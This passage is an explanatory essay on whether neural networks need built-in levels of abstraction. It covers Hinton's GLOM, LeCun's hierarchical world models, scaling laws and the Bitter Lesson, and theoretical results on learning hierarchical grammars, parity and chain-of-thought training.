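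The network reaches agreement over several rounds. In each round, the new vector for a patch combines its old value, predictions from the levels above and below, and an average over other patches at the same level, weighted towards vectors that are already similar. The predictions rely on geometry, because the position of a mouth relative to its face stays the same when the head moves. If mouths lie 3 units below the centre of a face and eyes 2 units above it, a mouth at height 10 and an eye at height 15 both predict a face centred at 13, so their vectors become more similar. An eye at height 30 predicts a centre at 28, so it must belong to a different face.

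A transformer's attention could in principle form similar islands of matching vectors, but its single vector per position mixes all the levels together. GLOM uses a separate vector for each level, so anyone could recover the tree by checking which vectors match.

GLOM was only an idea when Hinton published it, and the evidence that it works comes from small demonstrations, which don't establish that it would work at scale. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) trained a simplified version on pictures made of ellipses, using vectors of 500 numbers and ten rounds of updates. The network formed islands, but it learned from labelled examples, and arrangements of ellipses are much simpler than photographs. *Modern GLOM* (2026) still treats some basic problems as unsolved when a network uses attention to encode the hierarchy internally. Each part has to learn which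 whole it belongs to, and the vectors at higher levels tend to become the same for different wholes, which would merge every island into one. The paper proposes encoding the hierarchy outside the network instead.

### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun's version has far more money behind it. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, and then founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the company had raised $1.03 billion by March, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.

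AMI Labs aims to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe, according to its home page, *Real World. Real Intelligence*. The page doesn't list hierarchy among these aims. LeCun includes hierarchical planning in a longer version of them, but in an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said only that such systems would plan "possibly hierarchically".

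LeCun remains as critical of large language models as before. At Brown, he advised anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on them. In July he said they are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In Seoul on 12 October, he granted that they excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said most information about the physical world is much harder to predict, according to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, which relays a Korea Herald report.

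That complaint is narrower than LeCun's earlier one. In 2022, he wrote that such models could reason only in very limited ways and that giving one a goal on the fly was "essentially impossible". People now routinely give coding agents goals, and language models write research-level proofs. His doubts about robots and driving have held up better.

### Which of his objections concern hierarchy

Only some of LeCun's objections are about levels, and it is easy to credit the others to his hierarchical design.

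| Objection | What it concerns | Would levels answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Long plans need subgoals, and long forecasts need less detail | Hierarchy | Yes, if a system can learn them |
| Video and sensor readings are too unpredictable to generate in full | Noisy, continuous data | No, but a single JEPA might |
| Text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world | The source of the data | No |
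| Models need persistent memory | Memory | No |
| Agents built on language models act without predicting the consequences | Planning with a world model | Not by themselves, and one level may be enough |
| A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours | Sample complexity | Perhaps |

The 2022 paper's section "Scaling is not enough" gives two main reasons for that claim: models that generate tokens suit text but not video, and without abstract latent variables these models cannot explore alternative interpretations or search for the best course of action. Neither reason is a lack of levels, so AMI Labs could succeed with a single-level world model without settling whether networks need a hierarchy.

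LeCun supports the objection about text by comparing a large language model's training data with what a four-year-old has seen. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying about one byte a second, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because one glance at a room is nearly the same as the next. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, without any of this visual data.

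Others dispute LeCun's claim that generating video is the wrong way to learn about the world. Germanidis, in *Runway*, an essay sponsored by the video-generation company he helps to run, describes Praxis-1, a model that learns from video before developers adapt it to control particular robots. He has an obvious interest in the outcome, and a product launch is weaker evidence than a comparison with a JEPA trained on the same video would be. But if models like this control robots well, LeCun's objection to generating pixels will be hard to defend, though his argument for levels of abstraction could still hold.

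### Whether one level can teach the others

The main reply to the argument for built-in levels is that a model may have to learn the higher levels to predict well at the lowest. Suppose a character in a novel decides to fly to Paris, and several pages later the text says she "boarded the". A model that no longer represents her plan might give "plane" a probability of 0.5, for an error (negative log probability) of 0.69. One that still represents it might give 0.95, for an error of 0.05. Training a model to predict single words therefore rewards it for representing a plan that covers many pages.

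However, the benefit of tracking the plan may be small. If only one word in a thousand depends on the plan, tracking it lowers the average error by about 0.0006 per word. Gradient descent can still learn from a signal this small, given enough text. In video, the unpredictable leaves add a large error that knowing the driver's plans can't reduce. This is a good reason to remove the leaves before predicting, but it doesn't yet justify having two predictors.

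LeCun himself hypothesizes how prediction might produce abstractions. A system that predicts one part of an image from its surroundings would find edges. Predicting how a scene looks from a slightly different viewpoint would lead it to represent depth, which would make separate objects easy to identify. It could then learn that objects continue to exist when they pass out of sight. He expects the later steps to need predictions about objects over longer periods. A defender of the single-level approach would accept the early steps and ask why the later ones need a separate module.

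V-JEPA gives that defender some support. It learns by predicting the representation of a whole video from a version with parts missing, and it has no upper predictor. Yet LeCun credits it with "some level of common sense", citing research by Garrido and colleagues in which an understanding of intuitive physics emerged from training on natural videos. The result supports predicting representations, but it also suggests that one level of prediction can achieve more than the argument for a stack of predictors implies.

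A model can represent a plan without being able to plan with it. For example, it might encode that the traveller is on her way to the airport but be able to predict only the next fraction of a second. It would then lack the temporal abstraction that LeCun's upper predictor is meant to supply.

Language models can plan without built-in levels of abstraction when people have already named the longer steps. A model that has read many travel plans can write "take a taxi to the airport", consider what follows and only then work out how to find a taxi. LeCun's case is stronger where people have not supplied such descriptions. One of his examples is a modern jet engine, which has more than a thousand sensors. A system that forecast the engine's condition from the sensor readings would have to find the useful levels of description itself.

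## The case that scale and gradient training are enough

The idea that a network can learn higher levels by predicting at the lowest one is part of a broader view that gradient training on a large enough scale will produce general intelligence. The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for this broader view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In his strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data.

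Supporters also quote Hinton, who told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2020 that deep learning "is going to be able to do everything". He added that this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs and far more scale. A few months later he proposed GLOM, which shows that a researcher can trust gradient training completely and still want a different architecture.

The case has three parts, which concern the history of AI, how performance improves with size, and how gradients distribute credit. If one is wrong, the others could still be right.

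### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error), made the historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, methods based on search and learning repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge. In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost out to the deep search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, search and learning from self-play overtook programs built on human knowledge of the game 20 years later. Statistical methods won a speech recognition competition in the 1970s against systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

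Sutton explains this by the falling price of computation. Building knowledge into a system helps at once, but the gains level off, while search and learning keep improving as computers do. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a method that can use the extra power has about 100 times as much for the same money after ten years. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods that can discover things like space, objects and symmetries, rather than simple ideas about them.

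Parse trees written by linguists would clearly fall on the wrong side of that line. LeCun's stack of predictors is harder to place, because an engineer chooses the number of levels but the network learns what they contain. The winners in Sutton's examples also had some built-in structure. The chess and Go programs used tree search written by people, and he notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. Convolution builds in the knowledge that a cat looks much the same on the left of an image as on the right.

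The lesson that general methods using computation win in the end does not imply that every such method will solve every problem. Steven Byrnes pointed this out in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, a post about GPT-3 that he has since told readers not to take as his current view. Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* gives an example from the same history. Alpha-beta search, the technique behind the chess programs, could beat any human at chess, but no amount of it, even with clever heuristics, would have done the same at Go, which needed a different general method.

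Sutton doubts that language models are the right method. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people used his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton answered that the models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. He also said the lesson was an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years.

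By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he gives his impression that the fluent use of language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". His plans for the rest include an agent that learns abstractions suited to its world, with knowledge ranging from tiny movements to taking a plane between cities. Javed says the skill of forming new abstractions and planning with them is "totally missing" from current systems. So Sutton, whose essay people cite against built-in hierarchy, thinks the field still lacks a good way to learn one.

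### What the scaling laws measure

The second argument replaces history with a curve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They measured the loss L, the average error per token. When neither data nor computation was in short supply, the loss depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

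L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

With a billion parameters the formula gives 88,000^0.076, or about 2.38. With ten billion it gives about 1.99. In terms of probability, the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the right token rises from 9% to 14%. Data and computation follow the same kind of power law with different exponents, from which these figures follow:

| What increases | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
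|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 84% of its old value | 9,100-fold |
| Data | 0.095 | 80% | 1,500-fold |
| Training computation | 0.050 | 89% | 1,000,000-fold |

Researchers usually plot these laws on logarithmic axes, where they appear as straight lines. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* warns that such a line can look like steady progress while hiding sharply diminishing returns. The last column shows how sharply they diminish. But the laws also made progress predictable, which gave companies a reason to pay for the next model. The loss on Wikipedia and books fell in step with the loss on the training text, so the larger models were learning more than the quirks of one collection.

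In the finding most relevant to hierarchy, Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters roughly fixed. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. One might conclude from this small difference that architecture hardly matters.

That conclusion goes too far. By the formula above, a model needs about 50% more parameters to make up a 3% difference in loss, because the exponents are so small. The comparison also included only transformers, none of which had built-in levels of abstraction. Architecture did matter when the team compared transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a model has more context.

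Later work corrected the laws. Kaplan's team advised spending most of any extra computation on size: for ten times the computation, a model about five times as large and only twice the data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that size and data should grow equally. They fitted the formula

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

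where D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the three terms. The first is the loss of an ideal model, which remains because text is partly unpredictable, the second is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of limited training data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.99. Its successor Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the data, used roughly the same computation and has a predicted loss of 1.94. Chinchilla also did better on most tests.

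Even these constants are uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, they estimated the first term at about 1.82. The general pattern still holds, but the two estimates leave different amounts of room for improvement.

### From lower loss to general ability

A scaling law predicts only a model's loss, so the case for scale also needs an argument connecting loss with intelligence. Gwern argues that a model learns the easy regularities first, such as spelling and grammar, because they affect nearly every word. To keep lowering the loss, it then has to learn rarer ones, such as how an argument proceeds or what a character intends.

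This is plausible, but the curve cannot confirm it. In the earlier example of a character flying to Paris, tracking her plan lowered the average error by only 0.0006 per word. By Kaplan's formula, a model with a loss of 2 gets the same improvement from 0.4% more parameters. The loss would look the same whether the model had learned to follow plans or had memorised more place names.

As Skalse states it, the argument is that predicting text perfectly would require every ability people show in writing, and models get steadily better at predicting text, so with enough scale they will acquire all those abilities. He objects that a lookup table storing every passage it had seen, together with what came next, would satisfy the same premises, since with enough data it too would approach the best possible loss. But with the 50,257-token vocabulary of Kaplan's models, there are about 10^47 possible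 contexts of just ten tokens, far more than anyone could store.

The claim must therefore be that networks can reach general intelligence with a practical amount of data and computation. Skalse compares scaling that needs impractical amounts to building a ladder to the moon, since a ladder's height also grows smoothly with the material used. In particular, he doubted that there was enough text. His evidence for a limit is now weaker, because he pointed out that GPT-3 could not solve small mazes described in words, and GPT-6 Astra has since written a program to solve one. The lookup table example shows that the argument is incomplete, but not that language models resemble lookup tables.

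### How gradients give credit to intermediate levels

The third argument explains why nobody should have to specify the levels. Suppose a network computes an intermediate value h = a·x, then an output y = b·h, and its error is half the squared difference between y and the right answer t. The gradient for the first weight is

∂L/∂a = (y − t) · b · x

If x = 1, a = 0.5, b = 2 and t = 3, the output is 1 and the gradient with respect to a is −4, so raising a lowers the error. Training adjusts h without being given a correct value for it, because later steps depend on h. The same holds for a hundred steps, so if representing clauses would improve the output, training pushes the weights that could represent them in that direction.

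Now suppose h has to be a yes-or-no symbol, equal to 1 if a·x is above 0.3 and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in a leaves h at 1, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate how to adjust a. A system with such steps has to try alternatives, as Chollet's search over programs does. A gradient is more helpful than the clicks in Simon's safe because it indicates which way to turn every dial at once.

The gradient can be too weak to train an intermediate level. If b is zero, the gradient for a is also zero, so an intermediate level gets no training signal until a level above uses its output. The gradient can also shrink as it passes back through the layers. If each of 30 layers halved it, only about a billionth would reach the bottom. Transformers largely avoid this because each layer adds its output to the running sum, which gives the error a direct path back to the early layers.

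### The network that made coffee

Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut tested the idea on everyday action in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004). Psychologists had usually explained routines such as making coffee by schemas, mental units arranged in a hierarchy. The schema for making coffee activates one for adding sugar, which activates one for picking up the packet. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice had programmed such a hierarchy into a computer model in 2000.

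Botvinick and Plaut trained a small recurrent network. At each step it received a description of the object in view and the object in hand, and it chose the next action. Its hidden layer also received its own previous state, which served as a memory. The network learned to make coffee and tea through gradient training on example sequences. Both tasks include adding sugar. During that part, the network's internal states were similar for the two drinks but differed just enough to preserve which one it was making.

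When the researchers added a little random noise to those states, the network made the kind of slips people make, such as adding cream to tea. With more noise, its behaviour became disorganised, like that of some patients with brain damage. The wired-in hierarchy was unnecessary for learning this routine or explaining how it goes wrong.

Cooper and Shallice replied in *Hierarchical Schemas and Goals in the Control of Sequential Behavior* (2006) that the network lacked the flexibility of human action. For example, a person who wants sweet tea and finds the sugar bowl empty will look for a packet. A system that represents the goal can substitute the packet for the bowl in any context, but a network that has only learned sequences may need to have been trained on that substitution. Cooper and Shallice concluded that people need explicit schemas and goals that cause their behaviour.

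Their criticism counts against that network more than against gradient training. Botvinick and Plaut's network learned to make two drinks from a handful of sequences, so its training did little to favour separating goals from the ways of achieving them. Training on thousands of tasks would favour that separation much more. The coffee network shows that training can produce hierarchical behaviour, but it doesn't show how far that behaviour extends to new cases.

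### Whether people rely on hierarchy themselves

Another reply is that the sceptics demand something of networks that people rarely do. *How Hierarchical Is Language Use?* (Frank, Bod and Christiansen, 2012) argues that everyday speaking and listening depend mostly on word order and seldom on nested phrases. As evidence, it cites sentences such as "the coach smiled at the player tossed a frisbee", which means that someone tossed the player a frisbee. Readers slow down at "tossed" as if the player were doing the tossing. A reader guided only by the grammatical tree would not consider that reading, because the tree rules it out. The paper also cites studies in which models without phrase structure predicted reading times as well as grammars with it.

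Marten van Schijndel and William Schuler reported the opposite of that last result in *Hierarchic Syntax Improves Reading Time Prediction* (2015), using a stronger model of word sequences as the baseline. Even if ordinary conversation needs little hierarchy, people can still work out the sentence about the frisbee and write contracts and mathematical proofs with many nested conditions. General intelligence includes those abilities, so the argument at most lowers the standard for casual conversation.

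### A solution may exist without training finding it

Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem. According to the theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range to within any chosen margin of error, provided the layer is wide enough. This counters the claim that networks cannot represent a structure, at least for inputs of limited size. However, the theorem does not limit how wide the layer may need to be. For yes-or-no inputs, one unit for each possible combination is enough, but with 100 inputs this method would require 2^100 units.

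The theorem is also silent about training, and Skalse gives an example of the difference. Train a simple fully connected network to copy binary numbers, but show it only odd ones. It will not reliably copy even ones. The reason is easy to see from the last digit, which is 1 in every odd number. Suppose the network gives the probability that this digit is 1 as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the digit it has to copy. Weights of w = 10 and b = −5 copy it almost perfectly, giving 0.993 for a 1 and 0.007 for a 0. But in training x is always 1, so w and b always receive the same gradient. If both start at zero, they rise together, perhaps to 5 each. The network then gives 0.99995 for a 1, which is right, and 0.993 for a 0, which is wrong.

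Here the right solution exists and gradients pass through every step, yet training still finds another rule that fits the data. Sutton made the general point to Patel that when several solutions fit the data, nothing in gradient descent ensures that it picks one that generalises well. He thinks researchers have been producing good generalisation themselves, by trying things until something works. Patel replied that coding agents are getting better at choosing abstractions that programmers like, even though many designs would pass the same tests.

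The scaling answer is to repair the copying network by adding even numbers to its training data. Another repair is to use the same w and b for every digit, so that what the network learns from the other digits applies to the last one. Sharing weights this way is an inductive bias, and transformers have a similar one because they apply the same weights at every position. Their success is therefore poor evidence that architecture doesn't matter.

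Byrnes also worried about efficiency. Engineers programmed AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, to search through possible moves. A general network could in principle learn to imitate that search, but Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that this might be a million times less efficient than running it directly. Current models avoid much of this inefficiency by writing code and running it on an ordinary processor. This defense keeps the practical claim that the models can do the work, but abandons the stronger claim that a network can do everything inside its own layers.

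### What its defenders now mean by scale

In 2020 scaling mostly meant pretraining larger models to predict more text. It now also covers reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and computation at run time, where it writes a longer chain of thought or makes several attempts. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it reported that accuracy in mathematics rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at run time.

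Dario Amodei, who advised Kaplan's team and now runs Anthropic, defends the broad version. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he restated his 2017 "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which holds that clever techniques matter little compared with raw computation, plentiful and varied data, long training and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. He counts reinforcement learning as another such objective and said its gains follow the same kind of trend as pretraining's.

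Reinforcement learning fits the differentiability argument less well. When a model writes a chain of thought, it samples one token at a time, and no gradient passes through the sampling step. The simplest methods give a 2,000-token solution a single score, then raise or lower the probability of all its tokens together, including the useless ones. Written reasoning steps have helped language models a lot, but training identifies the useful ones partly by trial and error.

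The wider definition also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If scale includes searching through written steps and running programs, part of what Chollet asked for counts as scaling. Marcus similarly counts almost any software around a model as neurosymbolic. The two sides still disagree about whether someone has to design the levels.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long one of the strongest believers in scale, changed his emphasis in November 2025. He told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. He did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything, and he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A few days later he wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important, which he did not identify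 as hierarchy, would still be missing.

Patel's view lies between Amodei's and Sutton's. On a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared learning from human text to burning fossil fuels, which are limited but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. He expects language models to reach general intelligence first and then build successors that learn from experience, as Sutton wants.

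## Whether gradient training can discover a hierarchy from data

Gradient training can build an intermediate level only if a partly built one already improves the output a little, which depends on the data. Nobody knows the full hierarchy behind real text or images, so it is hard to tell whether a network has found it. Theorists therefore test networks on artificial languages whose hierarchy they designed. Many use the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*.

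### A toy grammar with hidden levels

The model generates each string by starting with a label and replacing it with s symbols. It then replaces each of those with s symbols from the level below, and so on through L levels, so the final string has s^L symbols. Each symbol has m equally likely expansions, and no two symbols share one. The researchers draw these rules at random once and use them for every example. The learner sees only the label and the final string, and has to predict the labels of new strings.

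Here is a small grammar with L = 2, s = 2 and m = 2:

| Symbol | Possible expansions |
|---|---|
| Label X | a b, or c a |
| Label Y | b c, or c b |
| a | 1 2, or 3 1 |
| b | 1 1, or 2 3 |
| c | 2 2, or 1 3 |

For example, X might branch into a and b. Then a might branch into 3 and 1, and b into 1 and 1. The learner receives the string 3111 and the label X, but not a or b.

This grammar produces only 16 strings, so a learner could memorise them. With m = 4, s = 2 and four levels, each label has 4^15 strings, about a billion.

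Deep networks seem to need far fewer examples than shallow ones to learn such a grammar. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, give the number as about m^L for a network with L layers and about m^(s^L) for a shallow network. For m = 4 and s = 2, this comes to:

| Levels | String length | Deep network | Shallow network |
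|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | about 4.3 billion |

Adding one more level multiplies the number of examples a deep network needs by four but squares the number a shallow network needs. These figures describe growth only and omit constant factors. In their experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks needed about m^L examples for each label, so a grammar with four labels and three levels would take about 256 examples.

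The shallow network's figure, 65,536, is the number of all possible strings of length eight when the grammar has four labels and four symbols at each level. So a shallow network has to see a large share of the strings that exist, which is close to memorising them. The experiments showed this for two-layer networks, but only on strings of four symbols, and nobody has proved it in general.

### How grouping synonyms saves examples

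A deep network can do better because some strings are interchangeable. In the small grammar, 12 and 31 both stand for a, so swapping one for the other never changes the label. Cagnetta and colleagues call such pairs synonyms. A learner that has never heard of a, b or c can still find them by counting how often each opening pair comes with the label X:

| First pair | Hidden symbol | Share labelled X |
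|---|---|---|
| 12 or 31 | a | 100% |
| 11 or 23 | b | 0% |
| 22 or 13 | c | 50% |

Synonyms always have the same share, so the learner can group pairs by their shares and replace each pair with the name of its group. This halves the length of the string and removes one level from the problem. The learner then only has to learn that a followed by b means X, whereas a learner that treats each string as a single pattern has to learn separately that 1211, 1223, 3111 and 3123 belong to X.

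In larger grammars the shares differ much less, because each level of random rules weakens the connection between a pair and the label. At the lowest level the typical difference is about m^(−L/2), and an estimate from N examples has an error of about 1/√N, again leaving out constant factors. The error therefore shrinks to the size of the difference at about m^L examples, which is where that figure comes from. With m = 4 and L = 3, the difference is 1/8 and this takes 64 examples. With L = 4, the difference is 1/16 and it takes 256. Groups at higher levels are closer to the label, so they take fewer examples to find.

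To check that networks learn these groups, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced pairs with their synonyms and measured how much the second layer's output changed. The swaps stopped affecting the output at about the number of training examples the network needed to predict labels well. The researchers trained all the layers of these convolutional networks together by ordinary gradient descent. Deep networks without the convolutional structure gave similar results.

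Deep networks needed an exponential number of examples when trained in the lazy regime, where the weights stay so close to their random starting values that the network learns no new features. This was true even when their layers matched the levels of the grammar, so depth alone was not enough.

### What the 2026 proofs establish

Experiments on small grammars cannot rule out that training fails on larger ones. Ren and colleagues proved that it can succeed on larger ones too, by showing that a deep convolutional network trained by gradient descent can learn the Random Hierarchy Model from about m^L examples. Their full bound has further factors, including the square of the vocabulary size, which matter little for very long strings but would raise the bound far above 64 in the three-level example.

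The proof assumes a network with one layer for each level of the grammar. Each layer cuts its input into blocks of exactly s symbols and applies the same weights to every block. This design helps the network a lot, because whoever builds it has to know the shape of the tree, though not the rules.

Training also proceeds one layer at a time, from the bottom up. Each layer learns to predict the label from the first block alone, ignoring the layers above. It then stays fixed and passes its predictions to the next layer. In the small grammar, the bottom layer would learn to output 100%, 0% or 50% for the first pair, and the next layer would use those numbers to identify a, b and c. Training each layer is a standard regression problem with a single best solution, so gradient descent can't get stuck on a worse one.

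The grammar must also be unambiguous, no block can be too rare, and blocks that are not synonyms must have noticeably different label shares. Ren and colleagues show that, under some restrictions, random rules very probably satisfy the last condition. They do not claim that all these conditions are necessary for learning a hierarchy. The theorem does not cover end-to-end training, and they leave open whether a network could also discover the shape of the tree.

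In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) studies residual networks, which keep a running sum as transformers do, and does not assume a tree. He also trains one layer at a time, but each example comes with many labels. A photograph of a car might also be labeled "wheel", "window", "curved line" and "dark region". The easiest labels are simple functions of the pixels, and each harder label is a simple function of easier ones.

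The network's first layer learns the labels it can predict directly from the input, without being told which labels are easy. Further layers make these predictions more reliable, until the network can use them to learn the next set of labels. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of labels and the size of the input.

This allows much deeper hierarchies than earlier proofs did. Given the right intermediate labels, the hardest label can be anything a circuit of reasonable size can compute. It could even be a cryptographic function, which Daniely thinks nobody could feasibly learn from inputs and answers alone.

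The result therefore depends on someone supplying the intermediate levels. Daniely argues that people do this routinely. He models a teacher's brain as a circuit and each label as a majority vote among randomly chosen neurons, and proves that enough such labels very probably form a hierarchy the network can learn. He suggests that people gave language models a huge number of labels at every level of difficulty by creating the internet.

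His theorem does not test this hypothesis about language models. He also acknowledges that a training example usually has only one of the labels that apply to it, such as "dog" without "animal". If he is right, the hierarchy is partly due to the people who wrote the training data. This resembles Sutton's point about the human knowledge in language models.

### When the output gives no hint of the parts

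Some hierarchies give gradient descent nothing to start from. The standard example is parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Parity is as hierarchical as a task can be, since the parity of a string follows from the parities of its two halves. It can even be written as a small grammar of the same kind:

| Symbol | Possible expansions | Share of strings labelled odd when this symbol comes first |
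|---|---|---|
| Label "even" | e e, or o o | |
| Label "odd" | e o, or o e | |
| e | 0 0, or 1 1 | 50% |
| o | 0 1, or 1 0 | 50% |

The string is odd half the time, whatever its first pair is. The shares that revealed a, b and c in the earlier grammar are now all the same, so they give no evidence that 01 and 10 belong together.

The gradient is zero for the same reason. Suppose the network starts by giving every string a probability p = 0.5 of being odd. Let t be 1 for odd strings and 0 for even ones, and let h be a feature that equals 1 when the first pair is o and 0 otherwise. The gradient for the weight from h to the output is the average of (p − t) · h. Among strings that begin with o, half contribute −0.5 and half +0.5, so the average is zero. The task requires h as an intermediate value, but h becomes useful only when another feature detects whether the second pair is o and a later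 layer combines the two.

Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, show that parity is the extreme case of a more general problem. They ask how much an output changes when a few of the inputs change. Let ρ be the correlation between each original input and its altered version. After one level of a hierarchy built from simple yes-or-no functions, the correlation is at most

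(1 − ε)ρ + ερ²

where ε measures how far each function is from a weighted sum of its inputs. For parity ε is 1, so the correlation is squared at every level. If it starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.43 after three levels, which cover eight bits, and to 0.03 after five levels, which cover 32. An output this sensitive has almost no correlation with any simple feature, so whatever gradient remains is lost in noise.

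From this they derive the minimum resources that fully connected networks need to learn the hierarchy when trained by noisy gradient descent. This minimum grows exponentially with the length of the input when every function in the hierarchy is like parity, but exponentially only with the number of levels when the functions have some linear part. An input of 1,024 bits has just ten levels of pairs, so the minimum in the second case is far lower and is compatible with the m^L result. Li and Mossel also assume that the inputs are independent. In text, nearby words help to predict one another, which gives a learner other ways to find the groups.

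Parity shows that a network may be unable to learn a hierarchy it can easily represent. A small network with the right weights computes the parity of eight bits without error.

### Why written steps help

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied how written intermediate steps affect whether gradient training can learn parity. Suppose the answer is the parity of eight particular bits out of 100, and the learner does not know which eight. There are about 186 billion possible sets, and predicting the answer from a set with only seven of the eight correct bits does no better than chance.

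Now suppose each training example also shows the parities of four pairs of those bits, then the parities of two groups of four, and then the answer. Each step depends on only two earlier values. The learner can find the right pair for each of the first four steps because there are only 4,950 pairs of bits, and the later steps combine results it already has.

Kim and Suzuki prove that, without training on intermediate steps, any gradient-based method of limited numerical precision needs many updates to learn parity. When the training error also covers the intermediate parities, a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update, provided it receives the correct earlier steps while it learns the next one. If it must rely on its own earlier steps, it can still learn efficiently when extra training data let it check them.

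The written steps serve the same purpose as Daniely's extra labels. A textbook that works through a calculation gives a language model a target at every line, while an answer key gives it only the final answer. A model trained by reinforcement learning on whether its answers are right doesn't get those extra targets, so it probably depends on having already learned to write useful steps.

### Whether a matching architecture changes the exponent

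Language models learn by predicting tokens rather than labels, and most are transformers, which have no tree built in. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, compared a transformer with a convolutional network built to match the grammar of the strings it was trained on. Both networks had four layers and learned to predict the last symbol of a 16-symbol string from the other 15. The transformer was simplified, with attention but no MLP terms.

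Both networks learned the grammar in stages, from the lowest hidden symbols upwards, but the transformer needed more examples to reach the higher levels. In the researchers' theory, a convolutional network needs about m^(ℓ+2) examples to learn the first ℓ hidden levels, and a transformer needs m^(2ℓ+1). Both figures have the same multiplier, which depends on the vocabulary. For m = 4 and before that multiplier, they are:

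| Hidden levels learned | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 16,384 |

Matching the architecture to the grammar changes the exponent of the learning curve, not just its constant factor. In one of the tested grammars, with m = 4 and 16 symbols at each level, each further hidden level the network learns cuts the excess loss (the loss above the lowest possible value) to about a quarter. Learning each further level takes four times as many examples for the convolutional network and 16 times as many for the transformer. The excess loss therefore falls roughly as 1/P for the convolutional network and 1/√P for the transformer, where P is the number of examples. To reduce it a hundredfold, the convolutional network needs 100 times the data and the transformer 10,000 times. The measured curves agreed with these predictions for several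 grammars.

The two networks also used different optimisers, so the researchers trained a transformer with the convolutional network's optimiser. The transformer's curve shifted by a constant factor but kept the same slope.

They then tested a network that looks at the same blocks as the convolutional one but has separate weights for each block. It kept pace with the convolutional network for the first two stages, then slowed to the transformer's rate. Sharing weights between blocks therefore seems to account for most of the convolutional network's advantage. The grammar's rules are the same everywhere, so a network that shares its weights can apply what it learns about one block to all the others. A transformer also shares weights between positions, but it has to learn which neighbouring symbols form a block. The experiment does not show exactly why the transformer's weight sharing does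 not give it the better exponent.

This is the best evidence in the section for building levels in, but it depends on having the right levels, since the convolutional network's blocks match the grammar's in every string. The researchers note that the result seems to contradict the usual view that transformers are better suited to sequences, and they suggest that attention might do better when the tree varies from one string to the next.

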